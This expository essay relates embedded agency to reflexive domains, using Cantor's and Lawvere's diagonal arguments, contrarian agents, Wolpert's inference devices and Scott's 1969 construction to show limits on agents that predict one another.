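# Reflexive domains and agents that model a world containing themselves

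## An agent inside the world it models

An embedded agent is part of the environment it reasons about, so a full model of the environment has to include the agent. A reflexive domain is a mathematical space whose points also act as functions on that space. Logicians and computer scientists developed reflexive domains to give meaning to programs that take programs, including themselves, as input. Researchers who study embedded agents need a similar structure, a collection of agents that each respond to the agents in that collection. The two subjects share the question of whether such a collection can exist and what its agents have to give up.

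A chess program is outside the world it models. It takes in a position and returns a move, but it is not one of the pieces on the board. The standard statement of the problem, *Embedded Agency* (2019) by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, compares an agent outside its environment with one inside it. Alexei plays a video game by watching a screen and pressing buttons, and can hold the whole game in mind because Alexei is not in it. Emmy tries to influence an environment while living inside it. An agent like Emmy has no clean input and output channels, is smaller than the environment, can reason about and alter itself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around it.

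Much of the theory of rational action describes agents that, like Alexei, are separate from the world they model. The best-known example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which assigns a weight to every computable environment, with more weight on simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is not computable. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call it a Cartesian dualist and point out that it is harder to compute than any environment among its hypotheses. AIXI therefore generally has no hypothesis that fits a world containing a second AIXI.

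The same difficulty arises in ordinary machine learning when several agents learn together. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe a regress in which one agent predicts another, which is predicting the first agent's predictions, and so on. Existing methods that account for other agents' learning often cut the regress short by assuming that those agents do not do the same. Meulemans and colleagues propose that an agent should instead hold beliefs about "universes", each containing the agent and its surroundings.

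Emmy faces two obstacles, size and self-reference. A fully detailed model of the environment would include a fully detailed model of Emmy, which would be as big as Emmy. Size is probably the lesser problem. A short program can obtain a complete copy of its own source code (programmers call this quining), so a full description of an agent can fit inside the agent. Working out what the described agent will do is harder. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who must map the final route of an unfinished road, but more paper would not help because the builders read the map and build the road differently to prove it wrong. If two agents each simulate the other to find out what it will do, every simulation contains a further simulation, and neither agent ever reaches a decision.

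In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish models of the environment (how observations depend on actions), the agent (how actions depend on observations), and the joint system (the sequence of actions and observations that the two actually produce together). The joint model, which they connect to embedded agency, can be far smaller than the environment model. In their example, the environment has one hidden bit. One action resets the bit by a fair coin flip, the other holds it fixed, and each observation is a noisy reading of it. An agent that might hold the bit for any length of time can pass through infinitely many degrees of belief about it, so the environment model needs infinitely many states. If a controller holds the bit at most twice between resets, the joint model needs only finitely many. But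 that joint model covers only what this one controller does. An agent deciding how to act has to compare policies that it may never follow, which requires a description of all the agents and all the policies at once.

### From agents to policies

Let X be the set of possible agents and Y the set of possible outputs. Y may be a pair of actions, {0, 1}, or the interval [0, 1], where a number gives the probability of action 1. A policy is a function from what an agent observes to an output. Game theorists usually let a policy (they call it a strategy) depend on the whole history of moves and percepts, as Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) do in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Garrabrant (2017), in *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, strips the setting down: an agent observes one other agent, and nothing else. One can picture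 it reading the other's source code. A policy is then a function from X to Y, and a single map carries the whole problem:

f : X → Y^X

The function space Y^X consists of all permitted functions from X to Y. The map f sends each agent to its policy, so f(a)(b) is what agent a does on observing agent b. Agent b can be a itself, since an agent may well meet a copy of itself.

Counting already makes trouble. Take three agents, P, Q and R, and two actions, and let every function be a permitted policy. A policy picks one of two actions for each of three observed agents, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 deterministic policies. Three agents can carry at most three of these, so at least five policies have no agent. Here is one way to fill the three places:

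| Agent | observes P | observes Q | observes R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No agent has the policies 001, 010, 011, 100 or 110. Five new agents could have them, but each new agent is also something else to observe. With eight agents there are 2^8 = 256 policies, and at least 248 of them have no agent. Cantor's theorem shows that the same shortfall occurs with infinite sets.

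The count holds only if every function is a permitted policy. If only constant policies are permitted, so that an agent acts the same way whomever it observes, the function space has two members and three agents are more than enough. This restriction is useless because the agents cannot respond to anyone, but it shows that limiting the permitted policies can make the function space small enough. In 1969 Dana Scott found a far less restrictive condition under which a space can be isomorphic to the space of its own self-maps.

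### Maps between a space and its function space

A surjection is a map that reaches every point of its target. If only constant policies are allowed, a map that sends P to "always 1" and both Q and R to "always 0" is a surjection, because at least one agent maps to each of the two policies.

An isomorphism is a permitted map with a permitted inverse. Doubling maps the interval [0, 1] to [0, 2], and halving maps it back, so the two intervals are isomorphic as spaces. An isomorphism between X and Y^X would match every policy with exactly one agent. A theory of agents does not need such a strong condition, because two programs with different source code can behave alike, and a surjection allows different agents to have the same policy.

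A space A is a retract of a space X if a permitted map s places A inside X and a permitted map r from X back to A undoes s, so that r(s(a)) = a for every point a in A. For example, the interval [0, 1] is a retract of the real line. The map r sends negative numbers to 0, numbers above 1 to 1, and every other number to itself.

If a space can represent all its permitted self-maps, it also solves the problem for any set of outputs that is a retract of it, as a commenter under *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* proved in a few lines. Let f be a surjection from X onto the space of permitted maps from X to X, and let Y be a retract of X, with maps s from Y to X and r from X to Y such that r∘s is the identity on Y. For any policy q from X to Y, s∘q is a map from X to X, so some agent x has f(x) = s∘q. Applying r afterwards gives r∘s∘q, which equals q, so every policy from X to Y has an agent.

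A map is continuous if its output changes as little as one likes when its input changes little enough. The map that takes p to 1 − p is continuous on [0, 1], but a rule that returns 1 when p is at least one half and 0 otherwise is not, because it jumps at one half. Garrabrant wants policies to be continuous so that a small change in an agent makes a small change in how others treat it. Another commenter noticed a drawback in Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. The best reply to an opponent's known probability of heads jumps at one half, so an agent with a continuous policy cannot play the game perfectly.

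A fixed point of a map is a point that the map sends to itself. The map from p to 1 − p has the fixed point 1/2 on [0, 1], but it has no fixed point on {0, 1}, where it swaps the two elements.

### The contrarian agent

The contrarian agent does the opposite of what the agent it observes would do on observing itself. Its policy is k(x) = 1 − f(x)(x). In the table, P plays 1 on observing itself, Q plays 0 and R plays 1, so the contrarian policy is 010, one of the five without an agent. No other way of filling the table would have made room for it. If some agent c had the policy k, its action on observing itself would satisfy

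f(c)(c) = 1 − f(c)(c)

and neither 0 nor 1 solves this equation. William Lawvere's theorem of 1969 makes the link to fixed points general.

Philosophers have argued about a physical device similar to this agent since the 1960s. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a tabletop box that anyone could build. It has a red and a green light, takes in a prediction of which one it will flash, and flashes the other. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, consider a predictor in the same world as such a box. The predictor must produce a prediction P equal to the later action A, but the box receives P and makes A equal to not-P, so the predictor must solve P = not-P. Extra knowledge or speed does not help. To show this, Rummens and Cuypers add a rule that the predictor falls back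 on P = 0 when it finds no solution. Everyone, including the predictor, can then work out that the action will be 1, but the predictor still cannot announce 1 without making it false. An observer outside the universe does not have this problem, so Rummens and Cuypers distinguish external predictability from embedded predictability.

Some agents can still predict a contrarian. Scott Aaronson points out in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that Alice can predict Bob if she has just slightly more computing power than he has, much as a program that runs for n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that runs for n^2 steps. This answer works for a single predictor but not for a population of agents that all predict one another, because Alice and Bob cannot each have more computing power than the other.

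Syrakos (2024) argues in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* that the paradox has no bearing on determinism and that it shows only that nobody can predict something while acting to disprove that prediction. This may well be right about determinism, but the contrarian remains a problem for the theory of agents, where the difficulty comes from taking a simple policy and trying to find an agent that follows it.

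If agents can randomize, their outputs are probabilities and the equation becomes p = 1 − p, which has the solution p = 1/2. Later in 2017, Garrabrant used this in *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem* for a similar agent called UnfairBot, which does the opposite of what its opponent does to it. A FairBot, which copies what its opponent does to it, would form a paradox with UnfairBot if both had to act deterministically. If they can randomize, each cooperates with probability 1/2. This solution shows only that the equation is consistent, and a space that contains such agents still has to be found.

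The contrarian is a convenient test for any proposed space of agents. Either the space doesn't contain a contrarian, or the contrarian gives no answer when it observes itself, or its answer is something other than a plain 0 or 1.

### Four requirements on a space of agents

Richness means that every permitted policy belongs to some agent, so f is a surjection. An embedded agent needs richness when it chooses, since a policy without an agent is an option nobody can take, even if it is the best one. It also needs richness when it predicts, because it has to give some weight to the other agents' actual policies. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth, and Meulemans and colleagues use it to show that their agents' predictions converge to the true probabilities. Without it, as Demski and Garrabrant note, an agent's beliefs can oscillate forever. Richness is easy to get by permitting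 very few policies, as the constant policies show, so one also has to check which policies a construction permits.

Answers are definite if f(a)(b) is an actual action, or an exact probability, for every pair of agents a and b. A computation that never halts does not give a definite answer, and neither does a range of possible values. Agents need definite answers because they have to act by some time. The two agents that simulate each other fail to give them, even though each has a clear program.

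In rock-paper-scissors, any move the opponent can foresee loses, so the usual solution is for each player to choose each move with probability 1/3. A space of only deterministic agents does not contain such a player. Embedded agents are also unsure which agents they face, so they need probability distributions over X as well as random outputs.

Computability means that a machine could carry out the agent's policy. An agent made of the same parts as its environment cannot rely, as AIXI does, on computations that the environment could not perform. A computable agent may still be far too slow to use. Wyeth and colleagues define degrees of computability. A function is computable in the strict sense if some Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) outputs its exact value. It is estimable if a machine can approximate the value to any precision chosen in advance. It is limit-computable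 if a machine can produce approximations that converge to the value, even if there is no way to tell how close they are.

Most policies belong to none of these levels. Even with two actions and nothing to observe, a deterministic policy for endless play is an infinite string of 0s and 1s, and there are uncountably many such strings but only countably many programs. If a construction permits uncomputable policies, richness requires it to include agents that no machine can run.

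## The diagonal argument from Cantor to Lawvere, and the predictors it rules out

In 1891 the mathematician Georg Cantor found a way to produce, from any list of infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, a sequence that is not on the list. The same method finds a missing policy in any table of agents. Here are P, Q and R again, with the action that each one takes on observing itself in bold:

| | observes P | observes Q | observes R |
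|---|---|---|---|
| P | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| R | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| Flipped diagonal | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Flipping the bold entries on the diagonal gives the contrarian's policy, 010. It differs from P's policy in the column for P, from Q's in the column for Q and from R's in the column for R, so it belongs to none of them.

Adding an agent S that plays 0, 1 and 0 on observing P, Q and R does not repair the table, because the table gains a column as well as a row, and S must also play something on observing S. If S plays 0 there, the new flipped diagonal has a 1 in that place, and if S plays 1, it has a 0. Either way, S matches the new flipped diagonal in the first three places and differs from it in the fourth. Higuchi (2026) makes the general point in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* that a larger table cannot help, because each new row also differs from the flipped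 diagonal at its own diagonal entry.

The argument also works when the table is infinite. With two actions, a policy amounts to a subset of the set X of agents, namely those against which it plays 1. Suppose a map f assigns a subset f(x) of X to each x in X, and let D be the set of all x in X that are not in f(x). If D were f(d) for some d, then d would be in D exactly when it was not in D. So no map from X to the subsets of X reaches all of them, which is Cantor's theorem.

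### Lawvere's theorem

Cantor's proof needs a flip that changes each output into a different one. F. William Lawvere replaced the flip with an arbitrary permitted map t from Y to Y. He worked in a cartesian closed category, where one can form pairs and function spaces much as with sets, but where the permitted maps may be restricted, for example to continuous or order-preserving ones. A point of X is a permitted map into X from an object with a single point. For ordinary sets, a point is an element.

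A map f from X to Y^X is point-surjective if every permitted map from X to Y is f(a) for some point a of X. Lawvere proved in *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* (1969, reprinted 2006) that if such an f exists, every permitted map from Y to Y has a fixed point.

The proof is short. Given t, define a policy h by

h(x) = t(f(x)(x))

An agent with this policy looks at x, finds what x would do on observing itself, and applies t to the result. The policy is permitted because each step is permitted: copying x to get the pair (x, x), evaluating f(x) at x, and applying t. Since f is point-surjective, some agent a has f(a) = h. Now let a observe itself:

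f(a)(a) = h(a) = t(f(a)(a))

The output y = f(a)(a) therefore satisfies t(y) = y.

The contrapositive of the theorem is an impossibility result. If some permitted t has no fixed point, then there is no point-surjective map from X to Y^X, whatever X is, and no agent implements the policy h. If Y is {0, 1} and t swaps the two actions, h is the contrarian's policy and the result is Cantor's theorem. In rock-paper-scissors, t can send each move to the move that beats it, so no agent can always beat what the observed agent would play against itself.

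When every function is permitted, every policy can have an agent only if there is a single possible output. If Y has two different elements, y₀ and y₁, then the map that sends y₀ to y₁ and everything else to y₀ has no fixed point, so some policy has no agent. As Higuchi observes, for ordinary sets a point-surjective map exists exactly when X is non-empty and Y has one element. Any theory in which agents have a choice of actions and every policy has an agent must therefore restrict which functions are permitted.

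For a given t, the proof uses only one agent, the one with the contrarian policy h. A collection of agents that lacks almost every other policy is still contradictory if it includes h. Restricting the collection therefore avoids the contradiction only if the restriction excludes h. The alternative is to change what counts as an answer.

### Programs that run programs

The halting problem is to write a program that decides whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such program exists, and this also follows from Lawvere's theorem.

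Lawvere's theorem applies to computable functions that give an answer for every input. It implies that no computable table F(e, n) with a 0 or 1 in every cell can have every such 0–1 function among its rows. The table misses 1 − F(n, n), which is computable because swapping 0 and 1 is computable. If a program H could decide the halting problem, we could number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and use H to fill in a table. For each e and n, we would use H to check whether program e halts on input n. If it does, we would run it and record the result if this is 0 or 1. In every other case we would record 0. Every computable 0–1 function would then be a row, because some program computes it. No such table exists, so H cannot exist.

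A universal program, which can run any program on any input, does exist. It avoids the contradiction because some cells of its table never receive an answer. There is also a contrarian program that, given n, runs program n on input n and flips the result. Given its own number, it has to finish running itself before it can return a result, so it runs forever.

Diagonal arguments also prove that some self-referential programs exist. By Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, for every computable function f that rewrites programs, some program e behaves exactly like its rewritten version f(e). Higuchi's proof follows the same pattern as Lawvere's. Let q(x) be the program that runs program x on input x, treats the result as the number of another program, and runs that program on q(x)'s own input. Let b be a program that computes f(q(x)) from x, and let e = q(b). Then e runs b on b, obtains f(q(b)),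 which is f(e), and runs f(e) on its own input, so e behaves exactly like f(e).

If f turns each program into one that prints that program's number, e prints its own number, like the quines of the previous section. If f turns each program into one that flips that program's final answer, e has to give the opposite of its own answer, which is possible only if it never gives a 0 or a 1.

Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* (2003) fits many other results into this pattern. Abramsky and Zvesper's *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010) lists the liar paradox, the recursion theorem and von Neumann's self-reproducing automata among them, and extends the method to the Brandenburger–Keisler paradox, which concerns one player's beliefs about another player's assumptions.

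### What the proof needs

Lawvere's proof uses the equation f(a) = h only after applying both sides to a point, so f need only be weakly point-surjective. This means that for every permitted policy h there is a point a such that f(a)(x) = h(x) for every point x. Agent a must respond to every point as h prescribes, but f(a) and h need not be the same map.

With ordinary sets there is no difference, because a function is determined by its values. In other categories two different maps can agree at every point. Higuchi gives an example with three elements, \*, a and b, and a symmetry that swaps a and b and fixes \*. Only maps that respect the symmetry are permitted, and the symmetry has no effect on the outputs 0 and 1. A point has to be an element that the symmetry fixes, so \* is the only point. One permitted map sends all three elements to 0, and another sends \* to 0 and both a and b to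 1. These two maps are different but agree at the only point.

One cannot weaken the condition to an epimorphism, another common generalization of a surjection. A map g from X to Z is an epimorphism if any two permitted maps out of Z that give the same result when applied after g are equal. For sets, the epimorphisms are exactly the surjections. For Hausdorff spaces (a large class of spaces that includes the real line), it is enough that the image of g comes arbitrarily close to every point of Z.

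nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* has a counterexample, which one can describe in terms of agents. Let the agents be the natural numbers and let each output be a point on a circle. A policy is then an infinite sequence of points on the circle. Countably many policies are enough to come as close as one likes to any policy on any finite set of opponents, so there is an epimorphism from the agents to the space of policies. Yet a half-turn of the circle has no fixed point, so by Lawvere's theorem some policy has no agent. The policy that gives the diagonal a half-turn is one example. Every agent differs from it by a half-turn on observing itself, although for any finite set of opponents some agent nearly matches it. A countable population can therefore approximate every policy without containing a contrarian, and approximate richness is much easier to get than exact richness.

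Epimorphisms can still lead to a contradiction in a topos, a category that can serve as a universe of sets. A topos has an object Ω of truth values, which may contain more than true and false. nLab proves that if there is an epimorphism from X to Ω^X, then true equals false. The epimorphism yields a point-surjective map from Ω^X to the function space of maps from Ω^X to Ω, so negation has a fixed point p by Lawvere's theorem. Since p equals not-p, p also equals "p and not-p", which is false. Then not-p is true, and because p equals not-p, true equals false. Replacing ordinary sets with another topos therefore does not provide an agent for every policy whose outputs are truth values. The proof does not apply to outputs in [0, 1], where the map from p to 1 − p has a fixed point.

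Lawvere's proof does not need function spaces either. Lawvere points out that the theorem can be stated for a table with two inputs, as in the halting example, so the category needs only products. Roberts (2021), in *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument*, removes still more of the structure, keeping only a suitable way to copy an input, so that x can appear both as the agent and as the thing it observes.

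### Ways around the theorem

One response is to permit fewer maps. Allowing only constant policies is an extreme case. In a cartesian closed category, removing the contrarian's policy requires removing the swap too, because the policy consists of permitted steps followed by the swap. The restriction must therefore remove every self-map of Y that has no fixed point. Suppose, for example, that 0 comes before 1 and maps must preserve this order. Of the four functions from {0, 1} to itself, only the two constant functions and the identity remain, and all three have fixed points. The drawback is that an agent that would respond to a 0 with a 1 can never respond to a 1 with a 0.

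A less severe option is to choose a larger Y whose permitted self-maps all have fixed points, such as the interval [0, 1] with continuous maps. If t is continuous, t(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, so it equals 0 at some p in [0, 1], and that p is a fixed point. The contrarian can then exist, but agents have to randomize, and none of them can play Matching Pennies perfectly.

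We can also accept partial answers by adding a third output, ⊥, which means that there is no answer yet. We place ⊥ below both 0 and 1, neither of which is below the other, and permit only maps that preserve this order. Of the 27 functions from {⊥, 0, 1} to itself, 11 preserve the order. All 11 have a fixed point, because nine send ⊥ to ⊥ and the other two are constant, with value 0 or 1. The flip is still permitted as long as it sends ⊥ to ⊥, and a contrarian that observes itself then gives no answer. The order rules out the map that sends ⊥ to 0, 0 to 1 and 1 to 0. To compute this map, a program would have to detect that another program will never answer, which would solve the halting problem.

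Roberts's result suggests that we could also forbid copying, since Lawvere's proof requires some way to use x twice. But embedded agents meet copies of themselves, and their source code is easy to copy, so this restriction would exclude many situations that a theory of such agents should cover.

None of these options produces a space of agents. Lawvere's theorem implies that Y must have the fixed-point property, meaning that all its permitted self-maps have fixed points, but it does not supply an X with a point-surjective map to Y^X. In *Self-Reference and Fixed Points* (1984), Jorge Soto-Andrade and Francisco Varela asked the converse question of whether every space with this property is a retract of a larger space that represents its own self-maps. If so, Y would also have an agent for every policy, by the retract argument in the previous section.

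Higuchi reports that Soto-Andrade and Varela obtained a result for ordered sets in which every increasing chain has a limit, with continuous maps between them. Higuchi does not state a converse for all categories, and stresses that any such statement must specify which larger spaces and retractions it allows. The converse is trivial for ordinary sets, since only one-element sets have the fixed-point property, but it is far from trivial for [0, 1] with continuous maps. Garrabrant's 2017 question is a version of the [0, 1] case.

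### Observers that measure themselves

Physicists and philosophers have used related arguments to study observers that belong to the system they observe. Breuer (1995) proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, and for deterministic and random ones.

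An observer inside a system can record what it has learned only in its own state. If two states of the whole system leave the observer in the same state, the observer cannot tell them apart. Mayburov explains in *Restrictions on Information Transfer in Quantum Measurements and State Collapse* that in the classical case such pairs exist because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system. If the world is three bits and the observer is two of them, the world has eight states and the observer has four, so some states of the world must look the same to the observer.

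At least in the classical case, then, Breuer's limit comes from size and not from a contrarian. The limit is compatible with a program containing its own source code, because source code stays the same while the program runs, and Breuer's theorem concerns the ability to distinguish every state the whole system might currently be in. An agent can therefore know its own program and still be unable to record its complete current state together with that of its surroundings.

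Aerts (2005), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, reached a similar conclusion by an explicitly diagonal argument. Aerts writes o(s, m) for the yes-or-no answer that an observer in state m gets when it tests a system in state s. When the observer tests itself, the answer is o(m, m), an entry on the diagonal. Aerts also assumes that for each state in which the observer tests a property correctly, there is another state in which it gives the opposite answers. This assumption serves the same purpose as the swap in Cantor's proof. Aerts concludes that an observer cannot perfectly observe whether its own observations are perfect, and so cannot perfectly observe its own state. The observer can still be right with high probability, and a second observer can check the first one's work, but the second observer's accuracy would then need checking too, and so on without end.

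Some limits on embedded observers depend on the laws of physics. In *The View from Within*, Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) study a deterministic toy world of classical particles, in which observers are physical systems that learn by interacting with other systems. An observer can learn at most half of another object's variables if its record consists of its own complete state and it has only partial information about the measuring system's initial state.

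An earlier paper by the same group, *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (2024), shows why self-measurement does not remove the limit in this world. The unknown momentum of the observer's pointer disturbs the measurement. The observer can measure that momentum with another pointer, but that pointer's momentum is also unknown. Gonda and colleagues also find that observers face tighter limits when they predict an object's future state than when they work out its past state, so an agent in this toy world may learn more by waiting until after the event.

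### Wolpert's inference devices

In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), David Wolpert looks for limits that would hold under any laws of physics, and he treats prediction, observation and memory in the same way. Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe. An inference device is a pair of functions on U, a setup S and a conclusion C. The setup S(u) is how the device is configured in history u, including which yes-or-no question it has to answer. The conclusion C(u) is 1 for yes and −1 for no, and each value occurs in some history.

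Let Γ be a quantity that varies between histories, such as tomorrow's weather. A device infers Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a possible setup with which the device correctly answers "Is Γ equal to γ?" in every history with that setup. If the weather can only be wet or dry, the device needs one setup in which it concludes 1 exactly when the weather is wet and another in which it concludes 1 exactly when the weather is dry. The definition does not depend on the device's speed, mechanism or computing power.

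No device can infer its own conclusion, C. It would have to answer whether C equals −1, and the correct answer is −C, so it would need C = −C, which is impossible. Wolpert turns this into a question about the outside world. He considers a computer in a deterministic universe that displays its prediction at time t. Under the laws of physics, the states of the universe at time t in which the display shows "yes" lead to a set of states at a later time. The computer is asked whether the universe will be outside that set. If it displays "yes", the universe will be inside the set, and if it displays "no", the universe will be outside, so either answer is wrong.

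Neither more time nor a program that explicitly contains the correct answer helps the computer. The argument holds even if the computer answers after the event, because the question is still about what the display shows. A late answer helps some observers in the toy world of Gonda and colleagues, but it cannot make a device right about a question of this kind.

This result is limited because the question is tailored to one computer, and a different device may be able to answer it. Wolpert proves that for any single quantity there is some device that infers it. The argument therefore rules out a device that infers everything, including facts that depend on its own conclusion, but it doesn't rule out most ordinary forecasting. Wolpert also rejects the broader claim that a prediction can never allow for the effects of its own announcement, and gives control theory as a counterexample.

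The result for two devices is more relevant to agents that model each other. Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Wolpert proved that two distinguishable devices cannot each infer the other's conclusion.

To see why, suppose they can. Device 1 must be able to answer whether device 2 concludes 1, so it has a setup that guarantees C₁ = C₂. Device 2 must be able to answer whether device 1 concludes −1, so it has a setup that guarantees C₂ = −C₁. Because the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both setups. In that history C₁ = C₂ = −C₁, which is impossible. The two devices are in the same position as a deterministic FairBot and UnfairBot. Answering a negated question makes a device act like a contrarian, even if it wasn't built as one.

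Wolpert illustrates the theorem with a grid. Each cell holds a purple particle and a yellow particle, and each particle's spin is up or down. The purple device chooses a row, the yellow device chooses a column, and each reports the spin of the particle of its own color in the cell where the row and column meet. For the purple device to infer the yellow one, the grid needs a row in which the two spins always agree and another in which they always differ. For the yellow device to infer the purple one, the grid needs a column of each kind. But a row in which the spins always agree crosses a column in which they always differ, so the spins in the cell they share would have to both agree and differ.

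### Mutual prediction that remains possible

Two devices can infer each other if they are not distinguishable. For example, if they share one dial, and one position of the dial makes their conclusions equal while another makes them opposite, each device can answer both questions about the other. But neither can be set up independently, so this is not much use to agents that may meet in any combination.

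Wolpert also shows that three devices can infer one another in a ring even if any two of them are distinguishable. In one example, each device has two settings. In setting 0 a device's conclusion agrees with that of the next device in the ring, and in setting 1 it differs. Going around the ring has to lead back to the original conclusion, so the number of devices in setting 1 must be even. Any two devices can be set freely, but their settings then determine the third. If all three could be set independently, the ring would be impossible.

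Each of these arrangements restricts which setups can occur together. Wolpert also defines a stronger notion of inference. A device strongly infers another if it can force the other into any setup and correctly answer questions about the resulting conclusion, much as a universal program can run another program on any input. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. This kind of prediction therefore works in only one direction, as it does when Alice has slightly more computing power than Bob.

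Two devices face a counting limit when their questions cover each other's questions as well as each other's answers. Wolpert calls a device self-aware if it has an explicit question alongside its answer, and if either of its two possible answers can occur with any question. A self-aware device with n possible questions therefore has 2n combinations of question and answer. A second device needs at least 2n questions to have one about each combination. If the second device is also self-aware, it has at least 4n combinations, so the first device needs at least 4n questions to cover them, but it has only n. Two self-aware devices with finitely many questions therefore cannot both have, let alone correctly answer, a question about each of the other's combinations. The counting argument does not rule this out for devices with infinitely many questions.

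Two devices can each predict the other approximately, within limits. Wolpert scores a device by its chance of being right minus its chance of being wrong, using the best setup for each question and averaging over the questions. A perfect device scores 1 and a device that guesses at random scores 0. If each device has two equally likely settings, chosen independently, the product of their scores is at most 1/4, and both can score 1/2 at the same time. Each then answers one of its two questions about the other device perfectly and guesses on the second, so on average it is right three times out of four.

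These devices always reach a conclusion. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, notes that an inference device might fail to reach one for some setups, just as a program may fail to halt. The proof that two distinguishable devices cannot infer each other would then have a gap, because the device meant to agree with the other and the device meant to differ may both give no answer.

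## Scott's space of 1969, isomorphic to its own function space

The untyped lambda calculus, which the logician Alonzo Church developed around 1930, is a notation in which any function can take any function as its input, including itself. A term is a variable, an application t(u) of one term to another, or an abstraction λx.t, which denotes the function that takes x to t. The main rule, β, is that (λx.t)(u) equals t with u substituted for x. For example, if ω is the term λx.x(x), then ω(u) equals u(u). Viewed as an agent, ω observes another agent and does whatever that agent would do if it observed itself. If ω observes itself, β turns ω(ω) into ω(ω) again, so the calculation never ends.

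Church first wanted a foundation for logic, but Kleene and Rosser proved his system inconsistent in 1935, as Scott (1980) recounts in *Lambda Calculus*. A smaller system containing only equations between terms survived, and Church and Rosser proved it consistent in 1936. Their proof concerns the rewriting of symbols and does not settle what the terms denote. Scott also found the proof fragile, because the theorem behind it fails once the calculus gains a natural operation for forming pairs. He wanted a model, a space D whose points are what the terms denote.

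Self-application alone is easy to model. Scott's example is the real numbers with x(y) = x + y, where every number acts as a function on every number, including itself, so 3(3) = 6. But no number represents ω, the function that takes each x to x(x), because such a number a would have to satisfy a + x = x + x for every x. The hard part is having enough points to represent the functions, since an ordinary set with more than one element has more self-maps than points.

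Scott distrusted the untyped calculus and thought that programming languages should have types, which normally rule out self-application (Ericson, *A Lean 4 Formalization of Scott's Continuous Lattices (1972)*, 2026). He told Andrej Bauer in an interview (*happy birthday dana*, 2022) that he spent the fall of 1969 in Oxford working with the computer scientist Christopher Strachey. That year he wrote a paper on a typed system with continuous functions and a fixed-point operator, published in 1993 as *A type-theoretical alternative to ISWIM, CUCH, OWHY*. In November, while trying to work out why untyped models were impossible, he realized that Cantor's obstacle disappears if D has to represent only its continuous self-maps.

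### Order as information

Scott's spaces contain incomplete outputs as well as complete ones. They are partially ordered by a relation ⊑, where x ⊑ y means that y contains all the information in x and possibly more. In the set {⊥, 0, 1} from the previous section, ⊥ is below both 0 and 1. A larger example is the set of all finite and infinite strings of 0s and 1s, where x ⊑ y if y begins with x. The empty string is ⊥, and 01 ⊑ 011, but neither 00 nor 01 is below the other.

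A directed set is a non-empty set of points in which any two points have an upper bound in the set. Increasing chains, such as 0, 01, 011, ..., are directed. A directed-complete partial order, or dcpo, is a partially ordered set in which every directed subset S has a least upper bound ⊔S. This point combines the information in all the members of S and adds nothing to it.

A map f between dcpos is monotone if x ⊑ y implies f(x) ⊑ f(y), so that extra input never cancels earlier output. It is Scott-continuous if it is monotone and, for every directed set S,

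f(⊔S) = ⊔{f(x) : x in S}

The map on strings that returns ⊤ ("yes") if the string contains a 1, and ⊥ otherwise, is continuous, because any 1 in an infinite string appears after finitely many digits. The map that returns ⊤ only for infinite strings is monotone but not continuous, since it returns ⊥ for 0, 00, 000 and so on, but ⊤ for their limit. No program computes this map, because it would have to read an infinite string to the end before answering. On a finite dcpo, every monotone map is continuous.

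A continuous map does not have to send ⊥ to ⊥. Paul Taylor explains in *Practical Foundations of Mathematics* that a program should be free to ignore its input, and so to finish even if the input never arrives.

The same maps are continuous in the topological sense. A set U is open in the Scott topology if it contains everything above each of its members and if, whenever it contains ⊔S for a directed set S, it also contains some member of S. An open set therefore resembles a property that one can confirm from partial information. In {⊥, ⊤}, the set {⊤} is open and {⊥} is not, since one can see that an answer has arrived but not that it will never arrive. In *Continuous Lattices* (1971), which contains the full construction of the model, Scott proves that the two definitions of continuity agree for complete lattices (partially ordered sets in which every subset has a least upper bound).

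The continuous maps from a dcpo D to a dcpo E form a dcpo, [D → E], in which f ⊑ g means that f(x) ⊑ g(x) for every x. Evaluation, which takes f and x to f(x), is continuous in both arguments together. Dcpos and continuous maps form a cartesian closed category, so Lawvere's theorem applies.

### The levels of the construction

Scott builds the space, D∞, from a sequence of levels. The smallest useful starting point is D₀ = {⊥, ⊤}, and each later level consists of the continuous self-maps of the one before it:

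Dₙ₊₁ = [Dₙ → Dₙ]

D₁ excludes only the swap, so its three elements are, in increasing order, the constant map ⊥, the identity and the constant map ⊤. A monotone self-map of this chain is a choice of three values that never decrease. There are ten such choices, so D₂ has ten elements.

| Level | Size with continuous maps | Size with all maps |
|---|---|---|
| D₀ | 2 | 2 |
| D₁ | 3 | 4 |
| D₂ | 10 | 256 |

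If all maps were allowed, the next level would have 256²⁵⁶ elements, a number with 617 digits. The levels built from continuous maps also keep growing, so no finite level equals its own function space. The construction therefore has to connect the levels and take a limit.

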